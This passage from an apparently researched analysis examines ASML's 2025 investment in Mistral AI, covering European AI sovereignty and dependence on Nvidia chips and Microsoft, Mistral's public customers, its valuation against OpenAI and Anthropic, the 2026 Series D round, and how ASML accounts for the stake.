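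Mistral sells through Azure because many customers already use it. Mensch told the inquiry that Europe imports 80% of its digital services from the large American cloud companies. The ASML deal did not reduce Mistral's need for those companies' sales channels, and its partnership with Microsoft has since grown. Customers can now also run Mistral's models through Microsoft's products in fully disconnected environments, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal*. That makes it harder for anyone to cut customers off remotely, though they still need Microsoft's software.

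Mistral's own data centres are in France and Sweden, so European authorities regulate them and European grids power them. But American companies also have many data centres in Europe, so location alone is weak evidence that Europe is less dependent. Mensch warned in May that American companies would use up France's spare electricity within two years, and that if Europe supplied only the power, 90% of the value would go elsewhere. Two months later, Mistral agreed to provide computing capacity to an American company, Microsoft.

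These positions are partly compatible. Mensch estimated that a company running AI services at scale keeps about half its revenue after paying for the data centre, and can spend that on research. If Mistral operates the site, some of Microsoft's money pays for European research, whereas Microsoft would keep the margin if it built its own. However, renting out capacity may be less profitable than selling AI services, and European customers cannot use the chips that Microsoft is using.

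### Nvidia as shareholder and supplier

Nvidia owns part of Mistral and makes the chips Mistral needs. In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks, including Bpifrance and BNP Paribas, to install and run 13,800 Nvidia chips in a data centre near Paris, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks. Much of the money that French lenders put into the data centre therefore went to Nvidia, a Californian company.

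Nvidia probably earns more from Mistral as a customer than it has invested as a shareholder. The seven smaller investors in the Series C, including Nvidia, put in about $67 million each on average. If only half the loan paid for chips, Nvidia received about six times that. Investing in a customer that spends the money on its products is attractive for Nvidia. It also benefits Mistral, since Nvidia has some reason to keep supplying the company when chips are scarce.

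Nvidia has power over Mistral because its chips have no good substitute, while its shares give it little. The American government can use that power too, by restricting exports. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on exports of AI chips to most of the world. France and the Netherlands were among 18 exempt allies, but Poland was not. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply, but another administration could write a new one.

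This is the basis of the objection that European AI has only moved its dependence from models to chips. Forkast writes that European AI sovereignty is "built on US-owned silicon", and cites an index from the think tank CNAS in which Nvidia supplies 45% of the sovereign AI projects the index tracks worldwide. The dependence may be growing. In October 2026, Euronews' *France carves its own path in AI race with Nvidia’s help* reported that Nvidia was betting almost $10 billion on Europe while Paris pushed for AI sovereignty.

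Mensch said under oath that the answer to whether Europe can compete without non-European suppliers is "obviously no", according to the Assemblée nationale. He wants Europe to think of sovereignty as leverage, which means making some of its own digital services and exporting a few so that it has something to withhold in a dispute. Olivier Sichel, who runs the state-owned investor Caisse des Dépôts, set a stricter standard, which Mistral can't meet by its own chief executive's account. When Sichel endorsed Mistral's computing service in August 2026, he called innovating without relying on foreign actors "an imperative for Europe", in a statement published by Mistral.

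Moving the dependence to chips is still an improvement in one respect, because Mistral's customers would have more time to adapt to a cutoff. Customers of an American online model lose it the same day the company withdraws it, but the chips already in France would keep working if Washington banned new exports. Mistral would fall behind over the following years as better chips came out elsewhere.

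### Does ASML give Europe leverage over chips?

Some supporters saw ASML as the answer to the chip problem. Yon-Courtin praised the deal for combining Europe's best semiconductor expertise with advanced AI, and O named ASML and 5G equipment as the two technologies that Europeans still hold. TSMC uses ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia depends on ASML too.

But ASML makes chipmaking machines, not chips. A European replacement for Nvidia's products would need a competitive design, software that developers are willing to use and an advanced factory. ASML's investment in Mistral paid for none of these. ASML was also just as important to the chip industry before it bought the shares.

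That leverage is also hard to use. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its most advanced machines, and it would have to threaten TSMC or Intel with a ban to influence Washington. ASML sells almost all its machines outside Europe, so a ban would hurt it badly. The machines also contain American technology, including light sources from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate. American pressure has already helped persuade the Dutch government not to license exports of EUV machines to China. The threat might deter an extreme American measure, but it won't get Mistral cheaper chips.

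### If the supplier leaves

Open weights are the best protection against a supplier that withdraws its product. Suppose a Belgian insurer sorts claims with a closed model that it uses over the internet. The developer can raise the price, retire the model or block the insurer's account. If the insurer downloads an open-weight model instead, it can run the model on its own computers with free software, and the developer cannot turn it off.

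To keep using a model, a customer needs a licence that lasts as well as a copy of the file. Mistral released its first model under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that can't be revoked as long as the user follows its terms. A customer that runs one of Mistral's closed models on its own machines also has a copy that works offline, but may have to stop using it when the contract ends.

An irrevocable licence would let the insurer keep using its model even if an American company bought Mistral, because the new owner could not recall files that thousands of people have already downloaded. But if the new owner stopped releasing models, the insurer's would slowly become outdated, with nobody from the developer to fix security problems or retrain it.

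This protection doesn't depend on the developer being European. The insurer could download Alibaba's Qwen and be equally safe from being cut off. Mensch's argument for a European model is that users inherit developers' choices. Those choices affect which code libraries a model uses when it writes software, how secure that software is, and whose views on culture and ethics its answers reflect.

ASML's money probably did the most good in reducing Europe's dependence. It helped pay for Large 4, whose weights anyone can now download, and for the engineers who install Mistral's models. It did not give Europe a substitute for the best American models. In May, Mensch claimed that Mistral's models could find all the software flaws publicly credited to Anthropic's Mythos, but finding a flaw that someone else has already described is easier than discovering it. He also warned against letting Mythos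 scan the French army's code. At the time, the EU was negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their best cybersecurity models, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. The EU would have had less reason to seek that access if Mistral's models had been as good.

### One company is not an industry

Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l'Europe de son retard sur l'IA ?* (2026) describes Europe's hopes for digital sovereignty as resting on Mistral alone. If Mistral fails or moves to California, Europe has no obvious replacement. A government that buys only from Mistral also depends on a single supplier, which can set the terms even though it is French.

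O replied that industries start with a few successes. He said that former employees of Criteo, a French advertising company, are still known for their AI expertise. He also said that a new company founded by the researcher Yann LeCun had recently raised about €1 billion within weeks, which he said would have been impossible in Europe ten years earlier. He wanted fifteen companies like it, but warned that LeCun would probably have to look outside Europe for the next round.

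Zu Fürstenberg's hope that other industrial companies would copy ASML has not come true at Mistral. ASML is the only European manufacturer among the investors Mistral named in its Series D announcement. Samsung, the industrial company that did follow, is Korean. Airbus and BMW are not among the named investors, but they buy from Mistral, which may help it more than a small shareholding would.

### Public customers since the round

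Mensch told the inquiry that governments could do more for European AI by buying it than by subsidising it, because suppliers can spend the revenue on research. He put public demand at nearly half of Europe's GDP, but that is close to total public spending, including pensions and salaries. Government purchases from suppliers are closer to a seventh of GDP, which is still a large market.

From memory, he estimated that public customers provided 20% of Mistral's software revenue, half of it from France. Mistral therefore doesn't rely mainly on state contracts. It has won some since the ASML deal, notably a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry, announced in January 2026. Mensch said that Mistral claims no say in how the armed forces use its products. That may matter as much as the company's nationality to a ministry worried about a supplier restricting how it uses the technology.

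Other examples are weaker evidence. Luxembourg's central administration uses Mistral, but the country announced that partnership in June 2025, before the round. The European Space Agency signed a letter of intent in September 2026 to explore uses in space engineering and Earth observation, but it has not yet placed an order (Belfiore, *ESA et Mistral unissent leurs forces pour accélérer l’IA en Europe*, 2026). The same month, the French cloud company NumSpot began offering Mistral's models to more public bodies and regulated businesses (LeMagIT, *PaaS IA souveraine*, 2026). NumSpot aims to provide them on a SecNumCloud platform, so a French agency could run a French model on a French cloud, though probably still on American chips.

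France has been slower to buy from Mistral than its politicians' enthusiasm suggests. Mensch said in May that Mistral had nothing in French central government on the scale of its work in Luxembourg. New purchasing rules may help. In September 2026, the French and Dutch governments jointly backed "targeted and proportionate" European content criteria in public purchasing (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). There is no sign that the ASML deal led to this, but Mistral would be among the first to benefit.

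The parliamentary inquiry adopted its report in July 2026, ten months after the round. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* says the inquiry heard 112 people and described France as "vassalised" by the American technology giants. Most of that dependence is on cloud services and everyday software, and ASML's investment was never likely to change it. At his own hearing, O had noticed that the National Assembly itself was using Zoom.

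## The price: was €11.7 billion justified?

Public contracts bring in only about a fifth of Mistral's software revenue, and its total software revenue was still small when ASML agreed to value the company at €11.7 billion. Mistral's very rapid growth supports that price, as do the high multiples of revenue that investors were paying for OpenAI and Anthropic. The arguments against it are that Mistral's sales were smaller than they looked, and that three quarters of the money came from ASML, a manufacturer with its own reasons to pay a high price.

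### What Mistral was earning

Fast-growing companies like to quote annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, because last year's total is soon out of date. Suppose a start-up bills €1 million in January and grows by the same percentage every month until it bills €10 million in December. Its annualised revenue is then €120 million, although it billed only about €49 million during the year.

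Annual recurring revenue is a narrower figure that includes only income the company expects to repeat, such as subscriptions, scaled up to a year. No accounting standard defines either term, so each company decides what to count.

Mistral does not publish regular results, but its executives and the press have given some figures:

| Date | Amount | Measure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $20 million | annualised revenue | Mensch, to the Financial Times a year later |
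| August 2025 | on course to pass $100 million | revenue for a year | Financial Times |
| September 2025 | €350 million | client contracts, per year | Mistral, reported by AFP |
| February 2026 | over $400 million | annualised revenue | Mensch, to the Financial Times |
| December 2026 | $1 billion | annual recurring revenue, forecast | Bergqvist, to Reuters |

The September 2025 figure doesn't fit well with the others. €350 million was about $410 million at the time, so if it measured revenue, Mistral hardly grew in the following five months. The figure probably included many signed contracts that were not yet bringing in money.

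The two figures from Mensch allow a rough estimate of what Mistral was really earning when ASML invested. If revenue grew by the same percentage each month between February 2025 and February 2026, annualised revenue in September was:

$20 million × 20^(7/12) ≈ $115 million

That agrees with the Financial Times report from August. If revenue instead grew by a constant dollar amount each month, annualised revenue in September was about $240 million. ASML therefore valued Mistral at between 57 and 120 times its annualised revenue. Dividing the valuation by the value of its contracts instead gives a multiple of 33, which makes the company look much cheaper.

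### Compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's round, announced a week before Mistral's, valued it at $183 billion. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at over $5 billion in August. OpenAI's employees sold shares in October 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. The New York Times had reported in August that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was $13 billion.

| | Valuation, autumn 2025 | Annualised revenue | Ratio | Revenue a few months later | Ratio of the same valuation to later revenue |
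|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | $13.7 billion | $115–240 million (estimate) | 57–120 | $400 million (February 2026) | 34 |
| Anthropic | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 | $14 billion (February 2026) | 13 |
| OpenAI | $500 billion | $13 billion | 38 | $20 billion (end of 2025) | 25 |

Mistral was expensive relative to its annualised revenue, with a ratio one and a half to three times those of its rivals. Using its €350 million of contracts instead gives a ratio of 33, which makes Mistral look slightly cheaper than both. But Anthropic's figure is based on actual monthly revenue, so Mistral's annualised revenue is the fairer comparison.

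Faster growth can justify a higher ratio, and Mistral's revenue was multiplying faster than either rival's. But growing twentyfold is much easier from $20 million than from $1 billion, roughly where Anthropic began 2025. Five months after the round, Mistral's September price was still 34 times its revenue, while Anthropic's was 13 times (last column of the table).

The price looks easier to justify if Mistral's latest forecast is right. In September 2026 Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that annual recurring revenue should reach $1 billion by December, and that business was growing especially fast in Asia and North America. ASML would then have invested at a valuation of about 14 times the annual recurring revenue Mistral reached 15 months later. But some of the $1 billion may come from renting out data-centre capacity, which usually has a lower margin than software.

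None of these ratios takes costs into account. They also only show how the companies were valued relative to one another, so if investors were overpaying for all three, a ratio in line with OpenAI's would not have made Mistral a good investment.

### The newest shares set the price

A post-money valuation can overstate a company's worth if the newest shares carry a preference, even when the latest investors pay a fair price for them.

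Halyard, the invented software company, sold €10 million of new shares at a post-money valuation of €100 million. Suppose those shares carry a standard preference, so their owners can take out their €10 million first. Suppose also that a buyer will pay either €100 million or €20 million for Halyard, and that both prices are equally likely.

| | Sale at €100 million | Sale at €20 million | Average |
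|---|---|---|---|
| New investors | €10 million | €10 million | €10 million |
| Everyone else | €90 million | €10 million | €50 million |
| Whole company | €100 million | €20 million | €60 million |

Ignoring interest, the new investors paid €10 million for shares worth €10 million. But the company is worth €60 million on average, and the headline valuation is €100 million. The entire €40 million difference comes from valuing the founders' unprotected shares at the price of the protected ones.

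Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They studied 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. From each company's legal filings, they worked out what every class of share would receive in a sale or stock-market listing. They then modelled the company's future value as uncertain, much as traders do when pricing options, and calculated the total value at which the newest investors had paid a fair price.

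The reported valuations were on average 48% above the model's values, and for 14 companies they were more than double. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

The companies with the biggest gaps had usually promised their newest investors more than a standard preference. In 15% of the sample, those investors were guaranteed a return if the company listed. The payments company Square made such a promise in 2014, when it sold shares at $15.46 each. It listed a year later at $9 and had to give those investors extra shares worth about $93 million, at the expense of its older shareholders.

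If Mistral's valuation was inflated by the average amount, the company was worth €7.9 billion in September 2025:

€11.7 billion ÷ 1.48 ≈ €7.9 billion

This is an illustration, because Mistral is French and the terms of its shares are private. The result also depends on how much a company's value can vary in the model, since protection is worth more when a bad outcome is more likely. A preference matters little if the company keeps growing, because holders then convert to ordinary shares and take their percentage.

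The study is also weaker evidence that ASML overpaid than it first appears, because ASML bought the newest shares, which had the best rights in the companies studied. ASML could have paid a fair price for its 11.1% even if Mistral as a whole was worth only €7.9 billion. Mistral's employees have the most reason to be careful with the €11.7 billion figure, because their options are probably for ordinary shares.

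### Why ASML could pay more than a fund

A venture capital fund that wants a 25% annual return over five years needs the share price to triple. If the fund had bought at ASML's price, Mistral would have to be worth about €36 billion by 2030, not counting any new money it raised.

ASML can also earn a return through its own business. Suppose the shares were worth only €1.1 billion to a fund, so ASML overpaid by €200 million. If working with Mistral saved ASML 1% of its €4.7 billion research budget each year for five years, it would gain €235 million and come out slightly ahead. ASML has not shown such a saving, but its managers could reasonably have hoped for one.

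ASML may have paid a premium. The valuation it agreed to was about 18% above the one Mistral had discussed with funds a month earlier, if the $10 billion reported then excluded the new money. But opening offers are often low, and Mistral may have used the first talks to get a better price from all investors.

Seven other investors paid the same price as ASML, and most of them, such as funds, had no lithography machines to improve with Mistral's AI. This is only weak evidence that the price was justified, because they invested little compared with ASML and all of them already owned Mistral shares, so a higher price let them report a higher value for those holdings. No new financial investor put a large sum into the September 2025 round.

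### The Series D

Mistral's next round was a better test of the price. On 8 September 2026, almost a year after the ASML deal, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion, or about $24 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round. The co-leads were PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the investment firm EQT manages.

The other new investors were Luxembourg, the private equity firm Advent, and funds and accounts that BlackRock manages. Seventeen existing shareholders also took part, including ASML and all seven investors that had joined it in the Series C. Mistral did not say how much any of the seventeen paid.

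*Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) cites a June Bloomberg report that Mistral was seeking about €3 billion at a valuation of roughly €20 billion, and that strong demand might push that higher. Demand was evidently strong enough to raise the valuation by about €1 billion.

The effect on ASML's original shares follows from the two amounts, taking the valuation as exactly €21 billion:

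| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-money valuation | €21 billion − €3 billion | €18 billion |
| Rise in the share price | 18 ÷ 11.7 | 1.54 times |
| Value of ASML's original shares | €1.3 billion × 1.54 | €2.0 billion |
| ASML's share of Mistral if it bought nothing more | 11.1% × 18 ÷ 21 | 9.5% |

On paper, ASML gained about €0.7 billion, or 54%, in a year, well above the 25% a year that the fund in the example wanted. ASML's actual share of Mistral is above 9.5%, because it bought more shares. It would have had to invest about €330 million to stay at 11.1%.

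These results assume that Mistral created no other shares between the two rounds. That was still true at the end of 2025, when ASML had 11.1% on a fully diluted basis, but Mistral may have issued shares in 2026 to staff or to the owners of Koyeb and Emmi AI. If it created 5% more shares, ASML's original stake was worth €1.9 billion and was 9.1% of the company after the round. The results also assume that the whole €3 billion bought new shares, and that a Series C share is worth as much as a Series D share. If the Series D investors are paid first in a sale, ASML's Series C shares are worth somewhat less than theirs.

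TNW describes PSG Equity as a backer since the Series C, but Mistral did not name it among that round's investors. PSG may have bought shares from an existing shareholder, or bought part of the €1.7 billion round later. Mistral probably did not sell many additional new shares in 2025, because that would have pushed ASML's stake below 11.1%.

In the Series D, other investors paid a higher price than ASML had. Samsung, one of ASML's largest customers, is like ASML a manufacturer that may have industrial reasons to invest, and the Scaleup Europe Fund has a political purpose. Advent, BlackRock and PSG are investing for financial return, so their participation is stronger evidence that ASML's strategic interests alone do not explain the 2025 price. That evidence would be stronger if Mistral had disclosed how much of the €3 billion they contributed.

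A higher price in a later round doesn't mean that Mistral makes a profit. Dina says Mistral is spending its cash quickly, partly on a €1.2 billion data-centre project in Sweden. That project costs more than Mistral expects to earn in a year. ASML hasn't made any money from its investment yet either. Investors in the Series D bought €3 billion of new shares from Mistral, and nobody offered to buy ASML's.

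Some of the increase may also be luck. Bergqvist linked demand for a European supplier to the politics of access to AI, and Landauro and Howcroft pointed to the American decision in June 2026 to limit foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, which ASML could not have known about in 2025. But the United States acted on 12 June, the day Bloomberg reported the funding talks, so most of the increase must have come from something else.

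Other AI companies' prices also rose. OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion in March 2026, including $122 billion of new money, so its share price was about 1.46 times its October 2025 level, close to Mistral's 1.54. Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and September 2026, from $183 billion to $965 billion, though part of the increase was new money. ASML's stake therefore did about as well as a stake in OpenAI and much worse than one in Anthropic.

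### How ASML accounts for the shares

ASML (2026) calls US GAAP, the American accounting rules, its primary standard and uses it for quarterly results. Dutch law also requires ASML to report under IFRS, the international rules. Because of ASML's stake in Mistral, the valuation of equity investments is one of the main differences between the two sets of accounts.

| | US GAAP | IFRS |
|---|---|---|
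| Basic method | cost, less any lasting loss of value | estimated fair value |
| When the value goes up | when someone pays a new price for the same or similar shares | whenever the estimate rises |
| Where ASML records the gain | net income | directly in equity |
| Value at the end of 2025 | about €1.3 billion | €1,736.7 million |

Under IFRS, ASML raised the value of its Mistral shares by €416.0 million within four months of the deal. With €18.5 million of other changes, this brought the value of its 11.1% stake to €1,736.7 million, which implies a valuation for Mistral of about €15.6 billion if every share is worth the same. The increase came from an estimate, since ASML's US GAAP accounts record no observable price change in 2025. The estimate now looks reasonable, because the Series D valued the same shares at about €2.0 billion just over eight months later.

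ASML has chosen an IFRS option that permanently keeps these gains out of its profit. If it sold the shares for twice what it paid, it would move the gain from one part of equity to another, and its IFRS net income would not change. Only dividends from Mistral would count as income. ASML also can't pay the unrealised gain out to its shareholders, because Dutch law requires it to hold that amount in a reserve.

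US GAAP works almost the other way round. ASML left the shares at cost in 2025, when it had no new transaction to use as evidence of their value. A transaction such as the Series D requires ASML to revalue the shares, adjust for any difference in rights, and report the gain in net income.

### Did ASML's third quarter include a gain?

ASML's third quarter ended on 27 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ASML Reports €11.66 Billion in Q3 Net Sales* (2026). Mistral had announced the Series D nineteen days earlier, so a gain of about €0.7 billion could have appeared in the results ASML published on 14 October.

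ASML's third-quarter profit was unusually high at €4.96 billion, well above market expectations, according to trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026). Sales rose by about 25% from the second quarter and net profit by about 70%, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026).

A better gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of the products, explains part of that gap. It rose from 54.0% to 57.5%. The rest can be estimated:

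| | Second quarter | Third quarter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | €9.3 billion | €11.66 billion | €2.4 billion |
| Gross profit | €5.02 billion | €6.71 billion | €1.69 billion |
| Gross profit after 18% tax | €4.12 billion | €5.50 billion | €1.38 billion |
| Net profit | €2.92 billion | €4.96 billion | €2.04 billion |

The second-quarter net profit in the table is ASML's reported €7.59 a share multiplied by about 385 million shares. If running costs stayed the same, the extra business explains €1.38 billion of the increase in net profit, leaving about €0.66 billion unexplained. If costs rose, the unexplained part would be larger.

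That is very close to the €0.7 billion expected from Mistral. The second quarter might have been unusually weak, for example because of the cost of job cuts, but comparing with the third quarter of 2025 instead leaves a similar amount. According to trend.at, Fouquet credited unexpectedly strong sales of upgrades for installed machines, but the gross profit already includes those sales.

ASML probably recorded a gain on its Mistral shares. This is an inference from totals, and another one-off item or a lower tax bill could have had the same effect. If the inference is right, about an eighth of ASML's profit in a record quarter came from shares it had not sold. Under the same rules, ASML would have to report a loss if Mistral later sold similar shares at a lower price.

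### Turning the shares into cash

ASML would lose money on its original shares only if Mistral's share price fell more than 35% below the Series D price. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, but ASML has a few ways to sell them.

ASML could sell its stake to another investor. There was demand for €3 billion of Mistral's shares in September 2026, so a buyer for €2 billion more is conceivable, probably at a discount. Investors might ask why the company that knows Mistral's technology best wanted to sell, and the shareholders' agreement may give others the right to buy first or restrict a sale altogether. ASML could also sell a small part of its stake in a later round, if Mistral lets existing shareholders sell. OpenAI's employees sold shares in a similar way in 2025.

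A takeover of Mistral would pay out every shareholder at once, but the founders have said they turn buyers away. Dividends are unlikely for years, because Mistral needs its cash for chips and research.

A stock-market listing is the most natural way for ASML to sell its stake. Preference shares usually become ordinary shares when a company lists, so ASML would give up any special protection in exchange for a market where it could sell. Large shareholders normally promise not to sell for about six months after a listing, and ASML would have to sell gradually after that to avoid pushing the price down. It would probably keep almost all of the proceeds, because Dutch companies generally pay no tax on gains from a stake of 5% or more.

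ASML is under no pressure to do any of this. At its third-quarter rate of profit, it earns the value of its original Mistral shares in about five weeks, and it could lose its seat on the Strategic Committee if it sold them.

Anthropic's investors got a public market for their shares in November 2026, but Mistral's may wait much longer. Mensch wants the company to list eventually, but Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft in September that the timing was "still up in the air" and that Mistral was not discussing it.
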